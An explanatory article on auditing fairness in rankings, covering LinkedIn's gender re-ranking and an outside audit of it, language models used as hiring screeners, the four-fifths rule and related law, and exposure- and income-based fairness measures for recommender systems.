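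The message counts support LinkedIn's conclusion that recruiters were no less satisfied with the new lists, because the changes were within about 1% and could easily have arisen by chance. But the counts are totals for all candidates, so they don't show whether women received more messages. LinkedIn also did not track interviews or hires, and its MinSkew measure gave the first 100 places equal weight. The experiment did show that the algorithm changes the list as intended.

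Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons for correcting the list instead of the model. A separate step at the end works with any model and needs little change to the existing system. It also runs after business rules that could change the balance, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. They describe the step as a "fail-safe" that can accompany efforts to reduce bias in the training data.

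### Whether LinkedIn still re-ranks

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) distinguishes equal treatment by a model from the expectations for an equitable product. One test of equal treatment is predictive parity, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in every group. On the product side, LinkedIn introduced "diversity nudges", which alert recruiters when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced (Thier, *Corporate America is still too male*, 2022). A nudge suggests different search filters, so it changes which candidates match the search but not their order.

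Behzad and colleagues audited the product from outside between December 2024 and May 2025 and saw no nudge in any of their searches. LinkedIn sells the full product only to established companies, after a meeting with a representative, for many thousands of dollars per recruiter a year. They therefore used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month, shows at most 1,000 people per search and 2,000 a day, and hides the details of people outside the account holder's network. The auditors collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and inferred gender mainly from first names. These labels matched manual ones for 95% of 5,700 profiles.

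| Cut-off | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MinSkew in the audit | −0.360 | −0.278 | −0.247 | −0.213 |

At k = 100, this is much closer to LinkedIn's figure for lists ranked by score (−0.259) than to its figure for re-ranked lists (−0.011). It is also further from zero than chance alone would produce for a 40% group (−0.09).

Mislabelled names explain little of the gap. If a page has ten women in 25 places and a tool mislabels 5% of people at random, the average MinSkew is about −0.07. The reference shares are a bigger worry because the 72 searches behind the table include general job titles such as "architect", for which the auditors collected only the first 200 results and could not count everyone who matched.

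The cleanest evidence comes from 12 searches in which the auditors could see more than 99% of the candidates. Women's skew was sharply negative near the top of many of these lists, and the lowest skew at every cut-off was for women. By chance, men would sometimes have had the lowest skew. But 11 of the 12 searches were for technology jobs, so the result may not hold in other fields. For the general job titles, the direction of the skew varied by occupation, with women under-represented near the top for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, and men for human resources managers and interior designers. These gaps were much larger when the auditors used national workforce figures as the reference than when they used the first 200 results.

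Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some form of re-ranking, because the gaps shrink further down the lists. This is weak evidence. For the searches with complete lists, they took the reference share from the list itself, so the gap had to reach zero by the end of the list. Some of these lists had only 111 to 166 people, so the gap at 100 had to be small whatever the algorithm. The jumps in skew at places 25, 50 and 75, where pages end, are harder to explain without some page-level adjustment.

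The adjustment does not look like DetGreedy as published in 2019. That algorithm keeps each gender less than one person short of its proportional share at any cutoff, so a group with a 40% share would have all ten of its places in the first 25. A MinSkew of −0.36 corresponds to seven places for that group. LinkedIn may have changed the algorithm, Recruiter Lite may differ from the full product, or the system may balance each search against a pool that the auditors could not see.

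Women dropped out of the first 25 and the first 50 results from day to day more often than men, by about seven percentage points. The auditors could not tell whether the people who disappeared had found jobs. Their race labels were unreliable, so they could separate only white candidates from everyone else, and they found no consistent racial pattern in the cleanest lists. LinkedIn also has limited data on race, since only about 6% of its American members have reported their race or ethnicity.

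How far recruiters read is also changing. According to Computer Weekly, LinkedIn claims that its AI agent, Hiring Assistant, reduces the number of profiles recruiters review by 62%. A recruiter who used to read all ten profiles in list A would now read about four, only one of them a woman's. The agent also does part of the selection, so an auditor would have to test its shortlist as well as the search results.

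### From the list to the choice

A fair ranking helps a group only if it changes whom its readers choose. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested this with 1,079 crowd workers playing employers. For each of three jobs (shopping, event staffing and help with moving), each worker saw ten candidates and picked four in order of preference. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small tasks, and the researchers replaced all the names with names common among white people.

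Every list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half. The participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, in a random order, or in DetGreedy's order with a reference share of 42% for women, their share of the platform. The researchers also showed versions in which they swapped only the candidates' genders.

In one list of ten people, the three women held the last three places. DetGreedy moved them to places 3, 5 and 8. Their skew at 10 stayed at −0.34, because the list still had the same ten people, while their skew at 5 rose from minus infinity to −0.05.

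The fairer order generally led participants to choose more women. The effect was weaker for jobs in which employers had a persistent gender preference, and stronger when the women's profiles resembled the men's. The order made no difference where participants already chose men and women at equal rates. Some participants said they had picked people from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced candidates a chance. Others knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another.

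The researchers chose lists that left room for improvement, so the effect would probably be smaller across all of TaskRabbit. The participants also had no real job to fill, and they could see all ten candidates without scrolling. A recruiter with hundreds of results pays less attention to the lower places, which could make the order matter more. The study still supports measuring employers' choices separately from the list, because re-ranking cannot remove an employer's own preference, and the skew on the page can be zero even when that preference exists.

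### Language models as screeners

Some employers let a language model make the first selection of job candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created pairs of candidates with the same education and work history but names typical of Black or white Americans. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. This produced 24,024 pairs per model for race and 48,048 for gender. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models.

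| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates and men. None of the later models significantly favoured white candidates, and several favoured Black candidates, with the largest gap at 3.01 points for a small Llama model. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training at first overcorrected the bias and later brought it closer to neutral, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

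For comparison, a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found that employers favoured white names by 1.6 points. The models' decisions were deterministic, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within only 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 of them. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the newest OpenAI models, so the results may differ for employers who leave it on.

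A gap in percentage points does not show how serious the difference is. If a model approves 90% of white candidates, a gap of 2.12 points means that Black candidates are approved 98% as often. If it approves 10%, they are approved only 79% as often. In an older field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names, although the gap was only about 3.2 points. An auditor should therefore ask for each group's approval rate.

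The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models. When an advertisement used agentic language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, the models gave women lower scores. The effect size was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Communal language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty. Wording that indirectly discourages some groups lowered the scores of non-white candidates by much more, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76.

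Most of this effect came from stating the candidate's group outright. Real résumés seldom do that, so the numbers probably overstate the effect on ordinary applicants. They still show that the results of an audit based on one set of advertisements may not apply to another. *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also from 2026, states in its subtitle that instrument effects rival demographic bias in audits of language models. One such effect is the order of the candidates. A model that tends to pick the first of two matched résumés, as most did in Rozado's experiment, can seem to prefer whichever group the auditor lists first.

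### Skew and the four-fifths guideline

American employment law uses the impact ratio to measure unequal results. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

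The impact ratio is closely related to skew at k. Suppose N people apply, of whom N_w are women and N_m are men, and n_w women and n_m men reach the top k. If the reference is the applicant pool, women's share of the top k divided by their reference share is

(n_w / k) / (N_w / N) = (n_w / N_w) × (N / k).

The first factor on the right is the women's selection rate, counting a place in the top k as selection. The second factor is the same for men, so it disappears when one ratio is divided by the other. Therefore

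skew for women − skew for men = ln(women's selection rate / men's selection rate) = ln(impact ratio).

Since ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, a group's impact ratio falls below four fifths when its skew is more than about 0.22 below that of the group with the highest skew. With any number of groups, the lowest impact ratio in a list is e^(MinSkew − MaxSkew).

In the running example, 40 women and 60 men match the search. If the page has three women and seven men, one woman fewer than parity, the selection rates are 7.5% and 11.7%, and the impact ratio is 0.64, which fails the guideline. The skews are −0.29 and +0.15, so the gap is −0.44, which is about ln 0.64.

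The four-fifths threshold applies to the gap between two groups' skews, so no single value of skew corresponds to it. With two groups, a group that is 10% of the pool has an impact ratio of four fifths when its skew is −0.20, a 40% group when its skew is −0.14, and a 90% group when its skew is −0.02. If the worse-off gender is 40% of the pool, LinkedIn's average MinSkew of −0.259 before re-ranking corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.67, and its average after re-ranking corresponds to 0.98. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* reports impact ratios of 0.77 and 0.67 for language models, which are equivalent to skew gaps of −0.26 and −0.40.

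Like skew, the four-fifths guideline is unreliable for a single page. If a ranker ignores gender and 40% of a large pool are women, then on 54% of pages of 25 candidates, one gender's selection rate will be less than four fifths of the other's.

A hiring system can meet a fairness threshold at every stage and still miss it overall. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, both stages pass if women reach the page at 90% of the men's rate and recruiters contact the women on it at 85% of the rate for men, but women's overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77. Because skew is a logarithm, the gaps at each stage add up, which makes it convenient for tracing where a shortfall arises.

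The impact ratio, like skew, ignores order within the top k. List A has an impact ratio of 1 at k = 10. If the auditor instead divides the average attention per woman by the average per man, the ratio is 0.84 under the geometric curve with a stopping rate of 0.1 and 0.73 under the logarithmic curve. The lower figure suggests that a recruiter who stops early may select fewer women, but it isn't a legal finding because the guideline concerns selection.

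### What New York City asks auditors to compute

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring tools for bias within a year before using them, and to publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculation in rules adopted in 2023. If a tool selects people, the auditor computes each group's impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor computes each group's scoring rate, the fraction of its members who score above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but the rules don't set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

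Scoring above the median means being in the top half of the ranking, so the calculation for scores is an impact ratio at k equal to half the sample, or a skew gap at that depth. With 100 applicants, 40 of them women, a tool that puts 20 women and 30 men in the top 50 has a perfect impact ratio of 1. All ten people on the first page could still be men, so an auditor who wants to know what happens in the part of the ranking that recruiters read has to compute skew or exposure as well.

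The rules cover people who have applied for a specific position, but not recruiters' searches for people who haven't applied, as on LinkedIn. Civil penalties are up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state comptroller audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

### Whether an employer may correct the list

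Re-ranking candidates by group, unlike measuring skew, changes their positions, and American law restricts it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, bars employers from altering the results of employment-related tests, or using different pass marks, because of a person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. DetGreedy moves people up or down partly because of their gender. It is unclear whether a relevance score counts as a test, and whether a search engine that ranks people who have not applied is selecting anyone. An employer who re-ranks its own applicants by group before choosing whom to interview is closer to what the statute describes.

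The Supreme Court set a related limit in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court held that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low skew on a few pages would hardly meet that standard. Employers can reduce the legal risk by changing criteria that apply to everyone, for instance by dropping a filter that excludes qualified women and has little to do with the job.

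The federal government has also stepped back from cases based on unequal results. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still bring such claims themselves. Some states have moved the other way. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

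The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and checks for bias in the data. It sets no numerical threshold like four fifths. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the amended text for the current date.

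### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case depends partly on how to group the data. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In May 2025 the federal court in northern California provisionally allowed applicants with age-discrimination claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

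On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective. According to Mills, the hearing on the collective is on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

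Pooling applicants from many employers can produce a misleading impact ratio, whatever the legal merits. The table shows two invented employers that each treat older and younger applicants alike.

| | Younger applicants | Younger selected | Older applicants | Older selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Employer 2 | 200 | 10 | 800 | 40 | 1.00 |
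| Both together | 1,000 | 410 | 1,000 | 140 | 0.34 |

The pooled ratio is low only because most older applicants applied to the employer that selects few people. Pooling can also hide discrimination if older people mostly apply where selection rates are high. An auditor avoids both errors by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results. That requires records of who applied for each job, how the software ranked them and where the employer stopped reading.

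## Using the measures in recommendation systems

A music service or an online shop makes a separate list for every user, often millions a day. Its providers are the people and companies that supply the recommended items. A musician gains little from appearing in one listener's list, but her income depends on how often she appears across all the lists. Auditors therefore usually add up exposure over many users and compare the totals, instead of scoring one list at a time.

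### Adding up attention over time

Biega and colleagues call a series of rankings fair if the ratio

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)

is the same for every item, where a_j is the item's attention in ranking j and r_j is its relevance there. They call this amortized attention. If the attention in each ranking adds up to 1, and so does the relevance, a fair series gives every item a total attention A equal to its total relevance R. The unfairness of a series is then the sum of |A − R| over all items.

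Suppose a music service lists two equally relevant songs, and listeners always see the first but have only a 50% chance of seeing the second. The first position then gets two thirds of the attention, although each song has half of the relevance. Unfairness is the sum of the absolute differences between each song's accumulated attention and accumulated relevance. It is 0.33 after one list and 333 after 1,000 lists in the same order. If the service alternates the order, unfairness returns to zero after every second list.

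If the songs have 60% and 40% of the relevance, the better one should come first in four lists out of five. The method by Biega and colleagues finds this pattern without knowing future requests. For each new list, it picks the order that leaves the smallest total unfairness so far, among the orders that keep at least a set fraction of the list's original DCG. Here it swaps the songs only in the third list, and after the fifth list each song's total exposure matches its total relevance. A swap keeps only 90% of the DCG, so a service that requires 95% can never swap these songs, and the unfairness grows by 0.13 with every list.

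The sum does not show how the unfairness is spread across songs. A sum of 1 can mean that one song is 0.5 short and another 0.5 over, or that ten songs are 0.05 short and ten are 0.05 over.

### Expected exposure

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, look at a single search or user and ask what would happen if the system answered the same request many times. Their principle is that items of the same relevance should have the same expected exposure. The target exposure of an item is its average over all the ideal orders, which are those that place every more relevant item above every less relevant one. The loss is the sum over items of

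(exposure − target)² = exposure² − 2 × exposure × target + target².

The first term measures how concentrated exposure is, and the second measures how much exposure goes to relevant items. The third does not depend on the system. The target exposure for the two equally relevant songs is 0.75 each.

| | Song 1 | Song 2 | Concentration | Relevance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every time | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.125 |
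| Alternating order | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 2.25 | 0 |

The target depends on how finely people grade relevance. The six job applicants from the earlier example have relevance scores between 0.76 and 0.81. If each score counts as its own grade, the sorted list is the only ideal order and has no loss, despite its 45% gap in exposure. If all six share one grade, the ideal is a random order.

Biega and colleagues also differ from Diaz and colleagues in adding up an item's attention across searches. Under amortized attention, a system could make up for attention an item lost on one search by showing it on another, to people who want something else.

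In offline tests, they randomized the results of 440 systems for 249 searches in two ways, by drawing items with probabilities based on their scores or by swapping random pairs. More randomness lowered both concentration and relevance, but drawing by score kept more relevance than swapping at every level of concentration. A standard quality measure is the same for both methods when computed on the original fixed lists. They also trained a model to give groups equal exposure, but the groups were bands of web pages by PageRank, a popularity score based on links, so the result is weak evidence about groups of people.

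### When lists and totals disagree

Skew at k can be zero on every page while one group is always ranked lower. If a service gives a million listeners list B from the earlier example, with songs in place of candidates, the average skew at 10 is zero. Women still get only 27% of the attention under the logarithmic curve, compared with a reference share of 40%.

Total exposure can also be fair when every page is unfair, as on the earlier site that put all the men first for some employers and all the women first for the rest. NDKL computed page by page would still be high there. Musicians' income depends on their total exposure, so an auditor who is concerned about them should add up exposure across pages before comparing it with the reference.

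A fair total can still be nearly worthless to the providers. Suppose half of the listeners like only folk and half like only metal. Each page shows the same two songs, a folk song recorded by a woman and a metal song recorded by a man. The table compares a service that puts the song each listener likes first with one that puts it second, again with a 50% chance that a listener sees the second song.

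| | Liked song first | Liked song second |
|---|---|---|
| Women's skew at 1, over all pages | 0 | 0 |
| Unfairness in amortized attention | 0 | 0 |
| DIR | 1 | 1 |
| Expected exposure loss per listener | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of the best possible DCG | 100% | 63% |

The second service halves both musicians' clicks, so every measure that compares their totals stays at parity. The expected exposure loss detects the problem because it compares exposure with relevance for each listener separately. The quality limit that Biega and colleagues set on each list also detects it. A fairness score for a recommender should therefore be reported with a quality score, preferably one computed per user.

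### Income instead of exposure

Several studies from 2026 question whether exposure is the right thing to distribute. Their experiments used simulations, some built from real logs, not a live service.

*Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's income as its exposure multiplied by what one unit of exposure earns at that moment. Income can mean revenue, orders or any other measurable benefit. The paper requires total income, not total exposure, to be proportional to relevance.

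Suppose a recommendation system shows two equally good restaurants to 1,000 people each per day. It shows one at lunchtime, when 10% of viewers book, and the other in mid-afternoon, when 2% do. Their exposure is equal, but one gets 100 bookings and the other 20. If the system swaps their times every second day, each averages 60 bookings a day.

Li and colleagues took documents and relevance labels from two standard search datasets and gave each document an unrelated income curve from real commercial logs. One set of curves came from 675 advertising campaigns and the other from 50,000 products in an online shop. They simulated 10,000 rankings and repeated this five times. The table shows results on the smaller dataset with the advertising curves, when the system is given the true relevance.

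| Method | Usefulness to searchers | Income unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 200.0 | 24.18 |
| Random order | 107.0 | 25.10 |
| MCFair, an older method adapted to income | 171.8 | 1.34 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 176.6 | 1.21 |

Most of the gain comes from targeting income, since the older method adapted to income performs almost as well as the new one. Li and colleagues adapted all the older fairness methods to income, so the experiment does not show how unequal income would be under a method that distributes only exposure. The new method also receives the earnings per view as an input. A real service would have to predict them, and its predictions could be less accurate for some groups than for others.

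Equal income can also be an odd goal when earnings per view depend on the item rather than the time of day. Suppose two equally relevant products earn 4 cents and 1 cent per view. To equalize their income over 100 views, the service has to show the first 20 times and the second 80 times. They then earn $1.60 in total, compared with $2.50 if each is shown 50 times.

### Providers who want different amounts

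An established brand may want sales, while a new one may first want people to see it. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, therefore give each provider two values, v_e for a view and v_b for a purchase. The provider's gain from a list is the sum over its items of

chance that the user sees the item × (v_e + relevance × v_b).

Each provider has a target gain, and the outcome is fair if all providers reach the same fraction of their targets. Setting v_e to 1, v_b to 0 and each target to the provider's average relevance turns this criterion into ordinary exposure fairness.

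Tu and colleagues tested the idea on four public datasets of product, business and beer reviews, with between 72 and 533 providers each. The datasets didn't include what the providers wanted, so the researchers drew the values and targets at random. In the musical instruments data, with relevance known, they compared two versions of FairCo, a method that raises items which have fallen behind their fair share. Unfairness was 4,020 for the version that aimed at exposure and 0.285 for the version that aimed at gains. It was 138,000 for sorting by relevance and 0.101 for the researchers' own method.

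The measure squares the gaps, so the gaps themselves differ by a factor of about 120 between the two versions of FairCo. A large difference was likely, because the exposure version had no information about the needs used to score it. The result shows that a method can't meet needs it doesn't account for, but not how much real providers' needs differ. On the beer data, the new method had a higher unfairness than a simple rule that picks the provider furthest behind its target, and then that provider's most relevant item (0.024 against 0.002).

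The targets also raise a practical problem. Tu and colleagues suggest that the platform negotiate them with providers, and that merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect more. Under such a rule, a provider that doubles its stated target is entitled to twice the gain. Large providers with more bargaining power would then have a claim to more attention, and the platform could call the result fair.

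Some providers fix their share by contract. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026) describes a system from the bank JPMorganChase for ordering financial content. The system aims to give each type of content a set share of the first places over all users, which means a skew at 1 of zero. In the paper's simulated data, five types were each due 20%. Ranking by predicted clicks gave the most popular type about 28% and the least popular about 11.5%, a skew of +0.34 and −0.55. In predictions from the logs of a short-video service, the figures were 23.3% and 15.1%, or +0.15 and −0.28. The system raises the scores of types that have fallen behind, with larger changes where the click predictions are less certain. When fairness was the only goal, a simple feedback rule came closer to the target shares than two versions that learned how to adjust the scores.

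### Matches that keep people on a platform

On a dating or recruiting site, the people in the lists are also customers who may leave. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* proposes a method, MRet, that ranks candidates by how much a recommendation would raise the user's and the candidate's chances of staying, added together. MRet learns a curve for each user that relates the number of matches to the probability of staying. The first few matches usually matter most.

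In a simulation with 1,000 users on each side, a site that maximized matches kept about the same share of users as one that recommended people at random, although it produced far more matches. MRet kept more users than either, while producing about 70% as many matches as the site that maximized them. FairCo, which here gave people exposure in proportion to their chance of matching, kept fewer users than MRet. It spread matches without regard to how many each person needed, so some users got more than enough and others too few.

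A second simulation used records from a large Japanese dating platform. The researchers took 1,000 men and 1,000 women with relatively many interactions and estimated the missing match probabilities. They built the retention curves from 60,000 records of whether people who logged in during February 2025 returned in March. Matches were rare in these data, and both FairCo and random recommendations kept significantly fewer users than maximizing matches did. MRet again kept the most users. The researchers conclude that fairness is at best a rough proxy for retention.

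However, the curves show only a correlation between matches and returning. Active or popular people may get more matches and also be more likely to return, so giving a match to an inactive user may raise their chance of returning by less than the curve implies. The simulation cannot test this, because it also uses the curves to decide who leaves. Retention is the platform's goal, and it can conflict with fairness to users. MRet gives little priority to a loyal user who would stay without matches, even if that person is as well suited as someone about to quit.

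### Unfairness between and within groups

The entropy index measures inequality among individual providers and can split it by group. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* uses it with logarithmic attention weights. For each provider, let s be its exposure divided by the average provider's exposure. The index has a setting α, and three of its versions are

GEI(0) = the average of ln(1/s),

GEI(1) = the average of s × ln s,

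GEI(2) = half the average of (s² − 1).

A provider's s is its share of exposure divided by an equal share, so ln s is a skew computed on exposure. GEI(0) is the negative of the average skew. GEI(1) is the sum of the skews, each weighted by the provider's share of exposure. This sum is the KL-divergence from equal shares, and NDKL uses the same kind of divergence at each prefix. GEI is most sensitive to providers with little exposure when α is low, and to providers with a lot when α is high.

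The index divides exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. If two folk labels each have an exposure of 3 and two metal labels each have an exposure of 1, GEI(2) is 0.125, and all of it lies between the groups. If each group instead has one label with an exposure of 3 and one with an exposure of 1, GEI(2) is still 0.125, but all of it lies within the groups. A measure that compares only the groups' average exposures would show a disparity in the first case but not the second.

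*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* computes the index for eight fairness methods on data from a games platform, an online shop and a beer review site. To make the methods comparable, the researchers tuned each one to keep about 90% of the original recommender's accuracy. The table shows results for two re-ranking methods on the beer data. Lower values are better.

| Method | GEI(0) | GEI(0.5) | GEI(1) | GEI(2) |
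|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairRec | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.95 |
| ElasticRank | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.56 |

FairRec is better for breweries that get little exposure, and ElasticRank is better at limiting the dominance of a few breweries. The researchers say that a platform should choose α to match the harm it is worried about before it compares methods. They took 12 cases in the games data where changing α reversed which method was better, and reran them with five random starts. Eleven of the reversals recurred in at least four of the five runs, and the other recurred in only one.

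The split between within-group and between-group inequality depends on how the auditor groups the providers. On the games data, most of the inequality lay within groups when the researchers grouped publishers by catalogue size, but a much larger part lay between groups when they used interactions per game instead. The split shows where the inequality is but doesn't identify its cause.

A provider without any exposure makes the logarithm in GEI(0) infinite, as an empty group does in skew. To avoid this, the researchers add a tiny constant to every provider's exposure. In one run on the games data, the original recommender left 23 of 42 providers without exposure, and its GEI(0) was 15.4, 11.7 or 7.9 depending on the constant. Changing the constant also reversed the order of two fairness methods, so an auditor should report the constant and the number of providers without exposure.

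### Catalogue size and missing data

One record label may have ten songs on a service and another 990. If each label gets half of the exposure, each of the small label's songs gets 99 times as much as each of the large label's. If every song gets the same exposure, the small label gets 1% of the total. The entropy-index study compares average exposure per item, which corresponds to the equal-exposure-per-song standard. The small label can exploit that standard by uploading its songs twice, which nearly doubles the total exposure it should get.

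The tests also tend to merge small providers or leave them out. The entropy-index researchers merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one artificial provider. In the beer data, this combined 614 breweries, almost half the total. The researchers acknowledge that merging can hide differences among small providers and change which method looks fairest. Tu and colleagues removed providers with fewer than 20 items. We can therefore learn little from these results about the newest and smallest providers, who are often the reason for measuring fairness.

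Merit is harder to measure than exposure because most users have never reacted to most items. In the online shop data, 42,003 users had 382,954 recorded interactions with 13,912 products, which covers 0.07% of the possible pairs. Users averaged about nine interactions each, of which the researchers kept roughly one for testing. With only one known relevant product per user, the undefined ratios described for the book data would affect nearly every user. Adding up relevance over all users before dividing avoids them, but a new provider with no interactions still has a measured merit of zero and therefore appears to deserve no exposure.

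Li and colleagues repeated their tests with a system that had to learn relevance from simulated clicks as it ran. On the smaller dataset, with about 19 documents per search, the usefulness of sorting by relevance fell only from 200 to 197. On the larger one, with about 120 documents per search, it fell from 200 to 102. Their fairness method also did worse on the larger dataset, and its income unfairness rose by about a third.

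### When past exposure becomes merit

A recommender is trained on data from its own earlier lists. Chinta and colleagues describe how popular content gets the top places and therefore the clicks that train the next model, which reinforces its advantage. The result can then look fair under a merit-based measure. Suppose two songs each appeal to 10% of listeners, and the service always shows them in the same order to 1,000 people, half of whom see the second place. The first song gets 100 clicks and the second gets 50. If the service treats clicks per list as relevance, its estimates are 0.10 and 0.05. The first song has twice the exposure and twice the estimated relevance, so DTR is 1. After the usual correction for position, both estimates are 0.10 and DTR is 2.

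Even the corrected estimate may stay low permanently for a song that a few early listeners skipped, because the service no longer shows it. Li and colleagues reduce this risk with a bonus for items that few people have seen. When the system chooses what to show, their formula raises an estimated relevance of 0.10 to 0.25 after three views, but only to 0.13 after 99 views. They leave the bonus out when they compute what each item deserves, so that a lack of data does not count as merit.

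There is little evidence on this feedback loop. Chinta and colleagues froze their click model before the ranking experiments, so its predictions could not respond to the new lists. The entropy index describes the exposure in one set of lists and does not account for feedback, a limitation acknowledged in the paper that proposed it. To detect the loop on a live service, an auditor can show a small random selection of items to some users, estimate relevance from their reactions, and check whether the merit-based score changes with these estimates.

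### Known faults of offline measures

Rampisela reviewed many measures computed on recorded data, without live users, and listed their faults. One fault is that no recommender can reach the best score. Suppose a service has 50,000 items and shows ten to each of 1,000 users. That gives 10,000 places, so at most a fifth of the items can appear. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, cannot fall below 0.80 here. A score of 0.81 therefore looks very unequal but is almost the best possible. The minimum of GEI(1) is ln 5, or 1.61, if every place counts equally.

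Other measures on the list are undefined for some outputs, for instance because of a division by zero, or barely react to the length of the recommended list. Some always give a fair score in certain settings. One of these is a rule that every item must get at least an equal share of the places, rounded down to a whole number. In the example, an equal share is 0.2 of a place, which rounds down to zero, so the service would pass even if it showed the same ten items to everyone. Rampisela proposes corrections for some of these faults and finds that others cannot be corrected. Before using any of these measures, an auditor can compute the best and worst scores possible with the service's numbers of users, places and items, and report where the service's score falls between them.
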